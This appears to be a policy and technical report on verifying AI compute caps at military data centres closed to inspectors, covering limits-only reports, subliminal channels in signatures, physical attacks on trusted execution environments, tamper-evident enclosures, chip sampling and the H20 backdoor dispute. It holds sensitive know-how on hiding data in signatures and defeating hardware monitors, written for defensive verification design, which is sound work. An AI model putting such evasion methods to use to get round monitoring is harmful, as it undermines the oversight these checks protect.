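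Militaries know this danger from other fields. US rules allow officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. In January 2018, people noticed that the fitness company Strava's global map of its users' exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases. The map named no soldiers, but their routes stood out in remote areas because few other people there used fitness trackers.

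In the limits-only version, all four rows of the table would read "within limit" if the limit on chips was at least 12,000. But a host state that needed far more compute for a war would have to fail the test, stop reporting or ask for a higher cap, and any of these would alert its rival.

### How often to report

Frequent reports catch violations sooner but reveal more about the site's work. Daily totals would show weekends, exercises and the start and end of large jobs. An annual total would hide nearly all of that but loosen the cap. If the limit were 4 × 10²⁵ a year instead of 10²⁵ a quarter, Enclave 07 could use the whole allowance in one 58-day run and produce a model with four times the training compute that the quarterly limit was meant to permit.

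Quarterly limits also leave a gap. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per quarter, the site could spread a single training run across the last 15 days of March and the first 15 days of April, performing 10²⁵ FLOP in each period. The run would use twice the cap, but each quarter's total would be within the limit.

The obvious fix is to apply the cap to every period of 90 consecutive days, not just to calendar quarters. The host state should use range proofs to show compliance rather than publish exact totals, because a rival could subtract the totals for overlapping periods from one another and see how the site's use changed from day to day. The chips could commit to their counts daily, and each quarter the host state could prove that all of the 90-day periods ending in it were within the cap. The rival would learn nothing else about the site's use. Bünz and colleagues' method combines many range proofs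 into one, which would need about 35 elements here, compared with 21 for a single period.

Delaying the release of a total would also reduce its military value. Figures for January to March might be harmless by September. But if a host state broke the cap in January, nobody outside would know for eight months.

### A signature that carries a second message

Besides leaks through the message's visible content, the host state has to worry about information that the signing hardware could hide in the message if a rival has tampered with that hardware or helped build it.

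This problem comes from a plan much like the aggregate report. Simmons (1998) recalls in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos at random, so that a Soviet first strike would have to hit all 1,000. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

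The plan depended on each sensor sending only one bit. Ten extra bits would be enough to identify a silo, since they can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. Simmons discovered that the signatures could hide extra information in what he called a subliminal channel. The first such channel could hold only a couple of bits, but by 1998, according to Simmons, the most popular signature schemes could potentially hide a couple of hundred.

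Many signature schemes use a fresh random number each time, so one message has a huge number of valid signatures. A device rigged to leak information can try random numbers until ten agreed positions in the signature match the ten bits it is meant to send. This takes about 1,000 attempts on average, which is very little work for a computer. The resulting signature is valid, so it passes the host country's check. In the schemes that Simmons examined in 1985, the hidden message could be as long as the visible one, and an outsider could not detect it without breaking the underlying cryptography.

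At Enclave 07, ten hidden bits could reveal what the limits-only report is meant to withhold. Four bits could identify the busiest of the quarter's 13 weeks, and the other six could give the total to within about 2% of the cap. The danger is greater if the AI chips' own signatures leave the site, because those chips handle the secret data directly. Eight thousand signatures with ten hidden bits each could carry 10 kilobytes a quarter, enough for several pages of text. A separate summing device that never sees the work has much less to leak.

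Anderson's remedy is a deterministic signature scheme such as RSA, which uses no random number. With a suitable form of RSA, each message has exactly one valid signature, so the host state can check for itself that the device has not hidden information in the signature. Some newer schemes are deterministic only if the signer follows the rules, which the host state could not confirm without the signer's private key.

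Every other field in the form should also have a fixed length and a fixed set of permitted values, with no serial numbers, free text or spare digits. Cankaya leaves timestamps out of the messages from monitoring devices because nobody can verify a timestamp's last few digits, which could carry data. Instead, each party records when each message arrives. With every field fixed, the host state could predict every bit of a limits-only report except the signature, which would have only one correct value.

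### Random numbers that nobody chose

Deterministic signatures prevent a chip from hiding data in its signatures, but it could still hide data in its commitments. Each commitment needs a random value r, and a rigged chip could keep trying values of r until the commitment contained the bits to be leaked. The randomness can't be removed, because a rival could then find the count by testing likely counts against the commitment.

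The chip and the host state could instead choose r together using a coin-flip protocol. The chip generates a random number and sends the host state a hash of it. The host state replies with a random number of its own, and r is the sum of the two. The chip then reveals its number so that the host state can check the hash and the commitment. Neither side could steer the result, because each fixes its number before receiving the other's. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use coin-flip protocols to generate random numbers in a gateway for AI data centres. They expect a demonstration model of the gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

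The verifier's nonce could also carry information into the site. It looks like random data, so it could hide a coded instruction to a chip that the rival had tampered with, such as which week to report on. The host state could guard against this by hashing the nonce together with a random number of its own and passing only the hash to the chips. The verifier could not control the hash, but the hash would still be fresh because it depends on a number the verifier has just sent.

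### Timing and deliberate faults

A device can also send information through the timing of its report. If the summing device could release its report at any second within an hour, the choice of second could carry nearly 12 bits. The host state can prevent this by holding the report and sending it at a fixed time, such as noon on 10 April.

A device could also hide information in the light it sends through an optical fibre, for example by slightly changing the brightness or colour. In Cankaya's design, the host's own equipment converts the incoming light into an electrical signal, then sends it on as new light, in batches or at random times. Only the ordinary digital message survives the conversion. A splitter returns a copy of the outgoing light to the original device, which can then check whether the host's equipment altered anything. For a short signed report, the signature would already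 reveal most alterations.

Deliberate faults are harder to eliminate. A dishonest device could produce a wrong answer so that the host state's computer would detect the mismatch and block the release. The missing report would itself be a signal to the verifier. Cankaya counts each such event as a one-bit leak and proposes that the parties agree on how many faults to allow before they investigate.

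How much information a fault can leak depends on how often the site reports. If an agreement tolerates one fault a year and reports are quarterly, the year has five possible outcomes (no fault, or a fault in one of the four quarters), which can convey about 2.3 bits. With daily reports, a single fault could fall on any of 365 days and convey about 8.5 bits. The host state could also abuse the fault allowance by claiming a fault in whichever quarter it exceeded the cap. A fault should therefore delay a report but never cancel it, and the repaired or replaced device should produce the same report from the stored counts.

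### One-way links and sheets of paper

A data diode is a link that can carry signals in only one direction. In Cankaya's version, only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light detector. The host state can also check for light travelling the wrong way by attaching a splitter, which is little more than two glass fibres fused together. Enclave 07 would need one diode for incoming nonces and another for outgoing reports.

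Cankaya's full system isn't suitable for an excluded enclave because it records evidence of every AI job for later checks inside the data centre and relies on physical monitoring of the site, perhaps by guards of mixed nationality. Cankaya also expects totals alone to be too weak to prevent secret AI development. The exit controls are easier to reuse because they mainly protect the host state, which can inspect them without letting anyone in. The verifier doesn't need to trust the diode if it can check the signature on the output.

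For a quarterly report, the site may not need a link, apart from the live line that a timed location check requires. Paper is safer than a memory stick, which has gigabytes of spare room and its own small processor. The form, an RSA signature and a range proof come to less than 2 kilobytes if the parties trust the summing device, so they fit in a single printed QR code. The host state could print the code on its own printer and hand the sheet to a courier.

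If the verifier doesn't trust the device and wants all 8,000 signed commitments, the message grows to about 3 megabytes. That is too much to fit on a sheet of paper, and the host state's security officers have over a thousand times as much data to check before releasing it.

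## Whether the hardware can resist the state that holds it

Cryptography can protect the total on its way out of Enclave 07, but it can't help if the chips sign a false number. The host state keeps the chips in its own building for years and admits no inspectors. Its national laboratories have the equipment to take chips apart, and it can buy and destroy as many chips of the same model as it likes for practice.

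The state could cheat by making a meter undercount, or by copying a chip's secret key and signing whatever figure it chose. It could also separate the accelerator from its monitoring hardware, so that the monitor records the chip as idle.

The host state's main handicap is that it has to tamper with the hardware without anyone noticing. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only while they can hide it, from overt ones, who would break the monitoring hardware openly and keep computing. Hardware that only reports past use has to deal with covert cheating, because a state that no longer cared about exposure could simply stop sending reports. They argue that hardware for this purpose only has to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces someone can find afterwards. Tamper-proofing, which would prevent interference altogether, is a much higher standard.

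The number of devices the host state must tamper with also matters. Running 1,300 chips at full speed would use up the quarterly cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the state would have to alter at least that many of its 8,000 chips to hide another 10²⁵ FLOP per quarter. But if the verifier relies on a summing device instead of signed commitments from every chip, the state only has to alter that device.

### Products built for a different adversary

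Commercial TEEs are designed on the assumption that the company holding the machine will protect it from physical attack, whereas a state might attack the hardware it holds. Customers mostly worry about other tenants, malicious software or a dishonest administrator, and rely on the cloud company to keep intruders out of the building. Chipmakers therefore often leave physical attacks out of their security claims. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

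In autumn 2025, university researchers published three physical attacks on the TEEs in server processors. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which each protect a whole virtual machine. The equipment for Battering RAM cost less than $50 and the equipment for WireTap about $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The third attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer servers and cost under $1,000, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025).

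| Attack | Products affected | What the researchers obtained | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys | Under $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | SGX attestation keys | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through stolen keys, NVIDIA's confidential computing | Attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines | Under $1,000 |

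SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with the keys from TEE.fail can defeat NVIDIA's confidential computing by running AI workloads without any TEE protection. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (another name for TEEs), Schneier (2025) describes the attack as cheap and simple, and says it takes three minutes. The attacker must also control the server's operating system, but a host state already does.

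The chipmakers did not dispute the results. Intel replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, and that it would not list them as a vulnerability. It recommended an optional protection in its newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail, which became public four weeks after Battering RAM, affected the same processor generations. In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel still considered such attacks out of scope. AMD planned no fix for either attack that affected it, for the same reason (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025; *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

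Chipmakers can address attacks that their security claims exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that required physical access and fell outside the company's claims, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. The WireTap researchers proposed design changes to memory encryption that would mitigate their attack, according to SecurityWeek. A treaty could make such improvements a condition for using a chip, but someone would have to pay for protection that most commercial customers do not need.

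TEE.fail extracted keys from the servers' main processors, not from the GPUs. Each GPU signs with its own key, so the attack does not directly break the signed replies that a chip count would use. It would be a serious problem for a summing device built from an ordinary Intel or AMD server, because a host state that extracted the device's key could sign any total.

Intel advises customers to find out how well the owner of a machine protects it physically. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, draws a related distinction between proof of what software a machine is running and a statement of who controls the machine and whether it is safe from tampering. A cloud customer can get that statement from a company with a reputation to protect. At an excluded enclave, only the host state could make it, and the host state's honesty is in question.

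### A sealed enclosure around the chip

The flexHEG proposal puts a physical barrier between the host state and the hardware. This barrier, Petrie and Aarne's secure enclosure, could surround a single chip, a circuit board, a server tray or an entire rack. The simplest version is a box that shows damage if someone opens it. Other versions would sense the intrusion and either erase the secret keys or permanently disable the accelerator.

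The designers could embed a fine mesh of conductive wire in the walls to detect an intrusion. Cutting or drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, and the electronics inside can respond within milliseconds. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and voltage disturbances. Petrie and Aarne would spread the sensors out and let each trigger the response independently, so that disabling one would not prevent the response. The sensors also need a battery, or the host state could switch off the power before it started cutting.

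A physically unclonable function can work without a battery. It would derive the chip's secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh, so damage to the mesh would change the key and stop the chip from producing valid signatures. But generating the key might take seconds, which could be too slow against some attacks. The key must also pass through ordinary circuits when the chip uses it, and a skilled attacker might read it there.

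For an excluded enclave, this is probably the most useful of the ideas, because the verifier would not need to visit, as it would to check a seal. A chip that has lost its key fails to respond to the quarterly count. Unfortunately, a chip that has broken down also fails to respond, and in the earlier example, 60 chips at Enclave 07 failed in one quarter. A host state could ruin dozens of chips while learning to open the enclosure and report them all as ordinary failures, unless inspectors examined the remains.

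The defences depend on different assumptions, most of which are harder to meet at a site inspectors cannot enter. The last column is partly inference.

| Defence | What it does | What the verifier has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Seal | Shows damage when someone opens the enclosure | An inspector will see it, and the host state cannot repair or copy it |
| Sensors that erase keys | Stop the chip from signing after an intrusion | The sensors cover every way in and react before the attacker has the key |
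| Unclonable function in the enclosure wall | Ties the key to an undamaged enclosure | Nobody can read the key while the chip is using it |
| Cameras | Record anyone who approaches the hardware | The pictures are genuine and the verifier can have someone check them |
| Guards | Watch the hardware continuously | The host state admits them and nobody bribes or deceives them |

An enclosure is harder to build for an AI chip because the chip's heat has to get out without leaving an opening for tools. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small room heater. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam with no straight path into the box, or running the coolant in a closed loop that releases its heat at the enclosure's wall.

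A rack-sized enclosure would be quicker to develop than one fitted tightly around each chip, but a single break-in would give the host state access to every accelerator inside. Technicians also could not replace a failed chip without opening the enclosure, so Petrie and Aarne suggest installing more accelerators than the system needs so that it keeps working if a few fail.

The best evidence that enclosures can work comes from cryptographic modules, which are small sealed computers that protect secret keys. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under the US standard, FIPS 140, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers did break an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how their defences work, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they would resist a state.

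Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They do not know how much it would cost to break each additional device, which matters a great deal when cheating requires breaking more than a thousand.

Petrie's alternative is to spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which would avoid relying on a single barrier. Ansari doubts that the blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, are large enough to contain their own defences. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against power measurements and voltage attacks takes a lot of extra space. An enclosure allows the defences to be concentrated in one place, but it also gives the attacker an obvious target.

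### How much protection is enough

Ansari thinks tamper-proof hardware is the wrong goal. Companies trying to avoid regulation would mostly attack software, and existing protections can make that expensive. States can edit a chip's circuits or read its internal signals with microscopic probes, but Ansari considers it "economically implausible" that they would do this to thousands of chips one by one. A backdoor added during manufacture would affect every chip at once. Ansari regards this as the more serious threat from a state, though it depends on who makes the hardware.

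Ansari recommends a standard for physical attacks that is modelled on the IAEA's. A state may be able to alter its own chips, but the alteration should leave evidence that someone can later find by inspecting the hardware, cutting a chip open or noticing an inconsistency in the registry.

The argument about scale may be too optimistic. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory machine takes a day to alter one chip. Ten machines could then alter the necessary 1,300 chips in 130 days, and a major military power could easily supply the machines and the time. It would be harder to alter that many chips without ruining a suspicious number or leaving a trace on any of them.

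Some physical attacks are also much faster. If each of Enclave 07's servers held eight GPUs, the site would have 1,000 servers, and at Schneier's figure of three minutes per server, one person could carry out TEE.fail on all of them in 50 hours. Those would be ordinary servers with no enclosure, so the 50-hour figure is little guide to how long a flexHEG would resist attack. It does suggest that nobody should assume an attack is too laborious before testing the actual hardware.

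Cankaya is more pessimistic about hardware alone, and considers full protection against a highly capable state unlikely soon, if ever, partly because the defenders do not know everything the attacker can do. Seals and unclonable functions are useful extra layers, but for the foreseeable future cameras, sensors or vetted guards would have to watch the equipment while it is in use.

Cankaya also points out that a state can practise on replicas in secret and use only the attacks that have become reliable. Even then, the attacker would have to get past every layer of protection at the real site each time, and the compromised monitor would have to keep producing believable records. Breaking the monitor would leave a gap in the records that the verifier could notice.

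In the talk *flexHEG*, AI safety researcher Davidad is more optimistic. Davidad argues that because any device occupies a limited volume with a surface around it, engineers should be able to list every physical route in or out, then monitor or block each one. Someone could still crush the device or slice it open, but it should "fail bricked", leaving neither usable computing power nor readable data. Davidad accepts that securing hardware this way is less certain than securing software, and that some of the component problems remain unsolved.

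Davidad's argument is a reason to fund the research, but does not show that anyone can build such an enclosure at a reasonable price. Engineers can only block the routes they know about. The flexHEG developers do not claim to have finished. In an earlier paper that Ansari quotes, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they expected early versions to compromise on security and thought high physical security "could take several years".

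Most of the disagreement about verification is over how much the hardware can do without people nearby. Ansari's standard requires somebody to look for the evidence, and Cankaya's requires somebody, or at least a camera, to watch. Neither is allowed in an excluded enclave, so it would need stronger hardware than a civilian data centre under the same treaty, although the civilian site might get the technology first.

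### When cheating stops being worthwhile

The verifier does not need to make cheating impossible if it can make it a bad bet. Cankaya uses a model from cryptography in which a covert adversary gives up when

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain from cheating.

If the host state believes that exposure would harm it five times as much as the hidden computing would benefit it, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it. Even a modest chance adds up if the cheating has to continue. A verifier with an independent 20% chance of catching the host state each quarter has a 93% chance of catching it at least once in three years.

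The condition is much harder to meet if the host state expects one secret training run to give it a decisive military advantage. It might accept a 90% chance of exposure, particularly if it thought the advantage would arrive before the other states could respond. The consequences of getting caught also depend on whether those states would act, which the chip's design cannot determine.

Whether the host state is deterred from tampering depends on its own estimate of the risk. It can practise on chips in a laboratory to estimate how often its alterations fail, but it cannot rehearse against a test that the verifier keeps secret. The verifier could therefore benefit from having several tests and not revealing in advance which it will use. But the host state would want to know what the tests are, if only to make sure that they do not expose military data.

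The verifier also has to distinguish cheating from malfunction. Cankaya warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flips a bit in memory. A host state that can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction has little to fear from detection, but the agreement will not last if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The parties would need to measure how often hardware fails each test when no one is cheating, and agree on a series of further examinations that ends with a finding on whether the host cheated.

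### Testing a random sample

Random sampling is a cheap way to raise the chance of detection. Suppose that inspectors can choose any of Enclave 07's 8,000 chips and that their test always recognizes an altered one. If a share f of the chips has been altered and the inspectors test n of them, the chance that they miss every altered chip is approximately

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of the chips were altered and inspectors tested a sample of 60, the chance that they would find no altered chips would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so they would find at least one about 95% of the time. If only 1% were altered, they would have to test about 300 for the same assurance.

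The table shows how much computing the altered chips could hide if they ran at full speed all quarter and their meters recorded nothing. The sample sizes assume that inspectors would not test the same chip twice.

| Altered chips | Share of the site | Hidden FLOP in a quarter | Share of the cap | Sample needed for about 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 16% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% | 17 |
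| 400 | 5% | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 31% | 60 |
| 80 | 1% | 6.2 × 10²³ | 6% | 300 |
| 8 | 0.1% | 6.2 × 10²² | 0.6% | 2,500 |

The verifier would have to test a large part of the site to catch a handful of altered chips, but so few chips could not hide much compute. To double its allowance, a host state would have to alter so many chips that a sample of 17 would probably expose it. The chance of catching large-scale cheating is a better argument for tamper-evident hardware than the cost of altering each chip, because it does not depend on alterations being expensive.

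The number of chips inspectors must sample depends on how well their test detects alterations. A skilled laboratory might leave so little trace that inspectors recognized only one in ten of the altered chips they tested. If 5% of the chips were altered, they would then need to sample about 600 chips instead of 60. If they could not recognize the alteration at all, testing every chip would not help.

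A test that wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips would produce at least one false alarm in about 45% of 60-chip samples. Inspectors could use a quick test to find suspicious chips and a slower, more reliable one to confirm tampering. The slower test might involve cutting the chip apart, so the parties would have to decide beforehand who watches and who keeps the pieces.

Sampling also works poorly for a single summing device, because testing 60 accelerators doesn't show whether that device is sound. The verifier could ask the site to use several summing devices of different designs and compare their totals. Alternatively, it could collect signed commitments from the chips, so that it doesn't have to trust any summing device.

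### Taking the sample outside the fence

Inspectors cannot do ordinary sampling at an excluded site because they cannot go in and pick the chips. If the host state picks them instead, it will choose chips it has not tampered with, and the calculation above no longer applies. The verifier could instead test chips before they enter the site or after they leave. No published procedure for excluded military sites appears to exist, so what follows is an inference from how the tests work.

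Testing before entry is the easier of the two, since the chips contain no secrets yet. Inspectors could take a random sample from each delivery, cut some of the chips open, and seal the rest in their enclosures. They could also record a physical fingerprint of every enclosure, such as the electrical properties of its mesh. This would show that the chips were sound when they arrived, but not whether the host state altered them over the next five years.

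To find later alterations, the verifier must be able to recall chips. Each chip's reply to the quarterly count could carry the anonymous tag described earlier. The verifier would pick 60 of the 8,000 tags at random and require the host state to hand over the chips that produced them. At a laboratory outside the fence, each chip would recalculate its tag to show that it was the one selected. The verifier would learn nothing about the identities of the other 7,940.

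A host state that had copied a chip's key might hand over an untouched chip that could produce the same tag. The fingerprint recorded before delivery is meant to expose this substitution. Speed also matters, because some alterations might be reversible. If technicians could remove an attachment without leaving a mark, a week's notice would be enough to hide it. The exact timing would matter less if the chip's enclosure permanently lost its key when opened.

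If a guarantee processor is in a separate expansion slot from the chip, the host state could alter the connection between them and leave both devices intact. To detect this, the verifier would have to collect the whole server tray, which a military is even less likely to release than the chip alone.

The 60 chips that fail each quarter are the right number and have to leave for destruction anyway, but they can't substitute for a random sample. The host state decides which chips to report as broken and would keep its altered ones running. Examining the failed chips is still worthwhile because it could reveal failed attempts at tampering, but it would not provide the 95% assurance in the table.

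Recalling random chips would also use up hardware. Few militaries would reinstall a chip after a rival's laboratory had examined it, so the site would have to replace each one. At an assumed $30,000 each, replacing 60 chips a quarter would cost $1.8 million a quarter, and the site would lose 3% of its stock each year. With a sample of 300, the loss would rise to 15% a year, which is much harder to justify to find violations equal to 6% of the cap.

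The bigger obstacle is military data. The accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but other components on the board may keep records, and officers may not trust anyone to identify them all. They would want to erase or remove those components before an inspection, which would let them remove evidence too. One compromise would be to test the chip in a laboratory at the perimeter, where the host state's officers could watch every test and keep the chip afterwards. They could then destroy it in front of the inspectors.

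An agreement would also have to cover chips selected for testing that the host state refused to hand over or claimed had been destroyed in an accident. If the state could withhold even a few without consequence, it would withhold the altered ones. The verifier would need to treat every missing chip as a failed test until the host state produced the remains.

Testing chips before entry and recalling random ones afterwards could together provide much of the information that inspectors would get inside the site, but neither would find accelerators that were never registered. Both would require the military to hand over equipment its rival had chosen, at short notice and perhaps during a crisis. If it refused, the verifier would have to rely on the enclosure alone, and the proposal's designers expect a determined state to defeat today's enclosures.

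## Whether a military would accept the hardware

The host state also has to trust the hardware, because it would run secret work on chips that a rival, or a company subject to the rival's laws, may have helped to design. It would also have to install parts whose only purpose is to give that rival information. No military appears to have said publicly whether it would accept this. The best evidence is how governments treat foreign chips they suspect of tracking users, and it suggests the negotiation would be difficult.

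### What a security officer would worry about

A military's most obvious worry is that the chips would secretly leak data. They handle the site's models and intelligence, so a chip rigged by a rival could copy any of it. An air gap leaves few ways to get the copy out. The chip could hide data in the signed total it reports, but a fixed message format can leave almost no room for this. Physical emissions are harder to control. Cankaya thinks radio waves and power lines could carry the most data, and recommends radio jamming and power-line filters.

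An off-switch would do the most harm in a war. An air gap blocks signals from outside, but a saboteur might not need to send one. A counter hidden among the H100's 80 billion transistors could make the chip fail when the count reached a preset value, and a month of testing would not reveal it. A 57-bit counter could run for three years, since a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second completes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ cycles in that time. But the saboteur would have to choose the date years ahead, without knowing when a war would start.

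A military might fear that the location check would help an enemy aim its missiles. A circle 200 km across is too large for targeting, and a rival's satellites have probably already found any large data centre. The fear is more reasonable for a small or mobile site. The chip count could also help an enemy after an attack. If 8,000 chips responded before a missile strike and 3,000 responded afterwards, the attacker would have signed evidence of the damage. A military would probably insist on the right to stop reporting in wartime.

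The rival might also know of a flaw that the host state has missed. Joint inspection makes this more likely, because the rival's engineers would study the design closely and could keep quiet about what they found. An air gap makes a flaw harder to exploit, but not impossible. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, which had no internet connection. The agreement could also delay repairs, because if the chips may run only approved firmware, the site cannot install an urgent fix until the verifier has approved it.

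Finally, a military that relies on a foreign maker can lose its supply of chips, spare parts and security fixes. Attestation adds the less familiar risk of forged reports. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new key, can produce valid reports without having the chip. A hostile maker could forge a report showing that the host state had broken the cap. A simple defence would be for the host state to countersign every genuine report, so that any report without its signature would be rejected.

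### The H20 dispute

China has already treated verification technology as a threat. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA and demanded that it explain the security risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to access a device without its owner's knowledge.

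The regulator's statement, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that US experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. It did not describe any flaw found in an H20. The regulator used American proposals to verify where chips are as a reason to suspect the chips China already had. A treaty that relied on similar features would face the same suspicion.

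NVIDIA denied the allegation, telling the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (carried in CTV News, *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*). NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that nobody should add such features, and cites the Clipper Chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency introduced this encryption chip in 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers soon found flaws that others could exploit.

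NVIDIA distinguishes hardware controls from optional software that the customer controls, and considers such software acceptable. That distinction has become less clear because the company now requires neoclouds outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence tracking software, which was previously optional. The software is not a kill switch, but a foreign military might reasonably ask whether a voluntary feature in its own chips could become compulsory too.

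The Chinese statement most relevant to an excluded military site came ten days before the summons. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and remotely control devices. According to Geopolitechs, the ministry suggested that "key confidential positions" could use Chinese-made chips and operating systems instead. This was security advice rather than a position on arms control, but it is hard to reconcile with installing a foreign meter on a military base.

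In August 2025, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using NVIDIA's H20 chips, especially for government and national-security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Beijing was more flexible about commercial use. In January 2026 it allowed three of China's largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

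Security was probably not Beijing's only motive. US officials had said publicly that selling the H20 could limit the growth of Huawei, NVIDIA's main Chinese competitor, which gave China a commercial reason to discourage purchases. There appears to be no public evidence of a backdoor in the H20. But a military can reject a component without proof that it is compromised, and a government can cite security when it has other reasons for rejecting one.

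Such a decision can also come quickly. China opened a security review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced 51 days later that the company had failed. Geopolitechs reports that some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products. An agreement that relied on foreign chips to measure compute could lose them just as quickly.

American legislation has kept the dispute going. A July 2025 draft of the location-tracking bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), states that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI to advance US foreign policy and national security. In the March 2026 version that Rehman quotes, the tracking requirement covers chips exported to foreign countries or transferred within them. According to Newsroom America, the strictest method under consideration would have the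 GPU itself signal its location.

Beijing objected again, this time on economic grounds, as the Senate moved in July 2026 to add this bill and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty would at least have to impose the same tracking on both sides.

### American rules on trusted chips

The United States is also wary of foreign chips. A Department of Defense instruction first issued in 2012 required military programmes to buy chips made specially for them from suppliers accredited by the department as trusted. The rule did not cover ordinary commercial GPUs, but it might cover a meter built specially for excluded enclaves.

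From December 2027, Section 5949 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics for critical systems if they contain chips from the Chinese manufacturers SMIC, ChangXin Memory or Yangtze Memory. If China supplied a monitoring device with a processor made by SMIC, its largest chip manufacturer, the Pentagon would need a waiver to install it.

An American supplier could also come under suspicion. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to NVIDIA's chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues recount that NVIDIA's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the chief executive. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times. The allegations concern a personal relationship, but even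 if the relationship had no effect on chip design, an American security officer might ask who has access to the company's signing keys.

Each side would therefore probably want its own country's chips in its own enclaves. That would ease many of the military's fears, but the host state's industry would then control the identity keys. The United States would have to trust Chinese firms not to misuse the keys in China's military chips, and China would have to trust NVIDIA in the same way. Gloria Z thinks an international agreement probably could not rely only on manufacturers based in one country.

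### Why inspecting the chips is not enough

Both governments could take the hardware apart before anyone installs it. They would find crude additions, such as a radio transmitter on a circuit board, but a change inside the silicon is much harder to spot.

Manufacturers add tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. A saboteur in the factory can change the dopants in a few transistors so that part of a circuit always produces the same output. Cankaya cites researchers who demonstrated this kind of sabotage, known as a hardware trojan. It leaves the circuit's layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it.

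Suppose the altered transistors are in the circuit that generates random numbers for encryption keys. The circuit is meant to supply 128 random bits, but the saboteur has fixed all except 32 of them. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. Such circuits usually scramble the bits before using them, in which case the results still look random in ordinary tests. The host state would believe its data was securely encrypted, but the saboteur could read any of it that left the building.

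The size of modern chips makes the search harder. A machine that examined a million transistors a second would need 22 hours to get through one H100, and its operators would have to take the chip apart layer by layer. They would then know what the factory had built, but not whether the design was safe. Spectre, a flaw that can trick a processor into exposing another program's memory, came from a standard technique for making processors faster. Engineers had used that technique deliberately, without realizing that attackers could exploit it.

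Random sampling also helps the host state much less than it helps the verifier. The verifier can ignore a single altered chip because one chip can hide very little computation, but a single chip that leaks information could be a disaster for the military. If one of Enclave 07's 8,000 chips were rigged and the host state cut open 60 at random, it would have a 0.75% chance of finding the rigged one. Sampling would work much better if a saboteur had altered every chip, although the host state would still have to recognize the alteration.

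Nuclear arms control offers a discouraging precedent. Cankaya reports that researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

Although the hardware cannot be proved secure, a military might still accept it. Armed forces already use equipment that nobody has proved secure, and they tolerate the risk because they need the equipment. A treaty meter does nothing for the soldiers who work beside it, and benefits their side only indirectly, because the rival must have one too.

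### Chips that both governments can audit

The flexHEG designers want to make the guarantee processor open enough for both governments to examine. Some of the simpler parts already exist. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source designs for a root of trust, so anyone can read and test them. Caliptra is meant to go inside larger data-centre chips. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, and that parties who distrust each other often share such security components.

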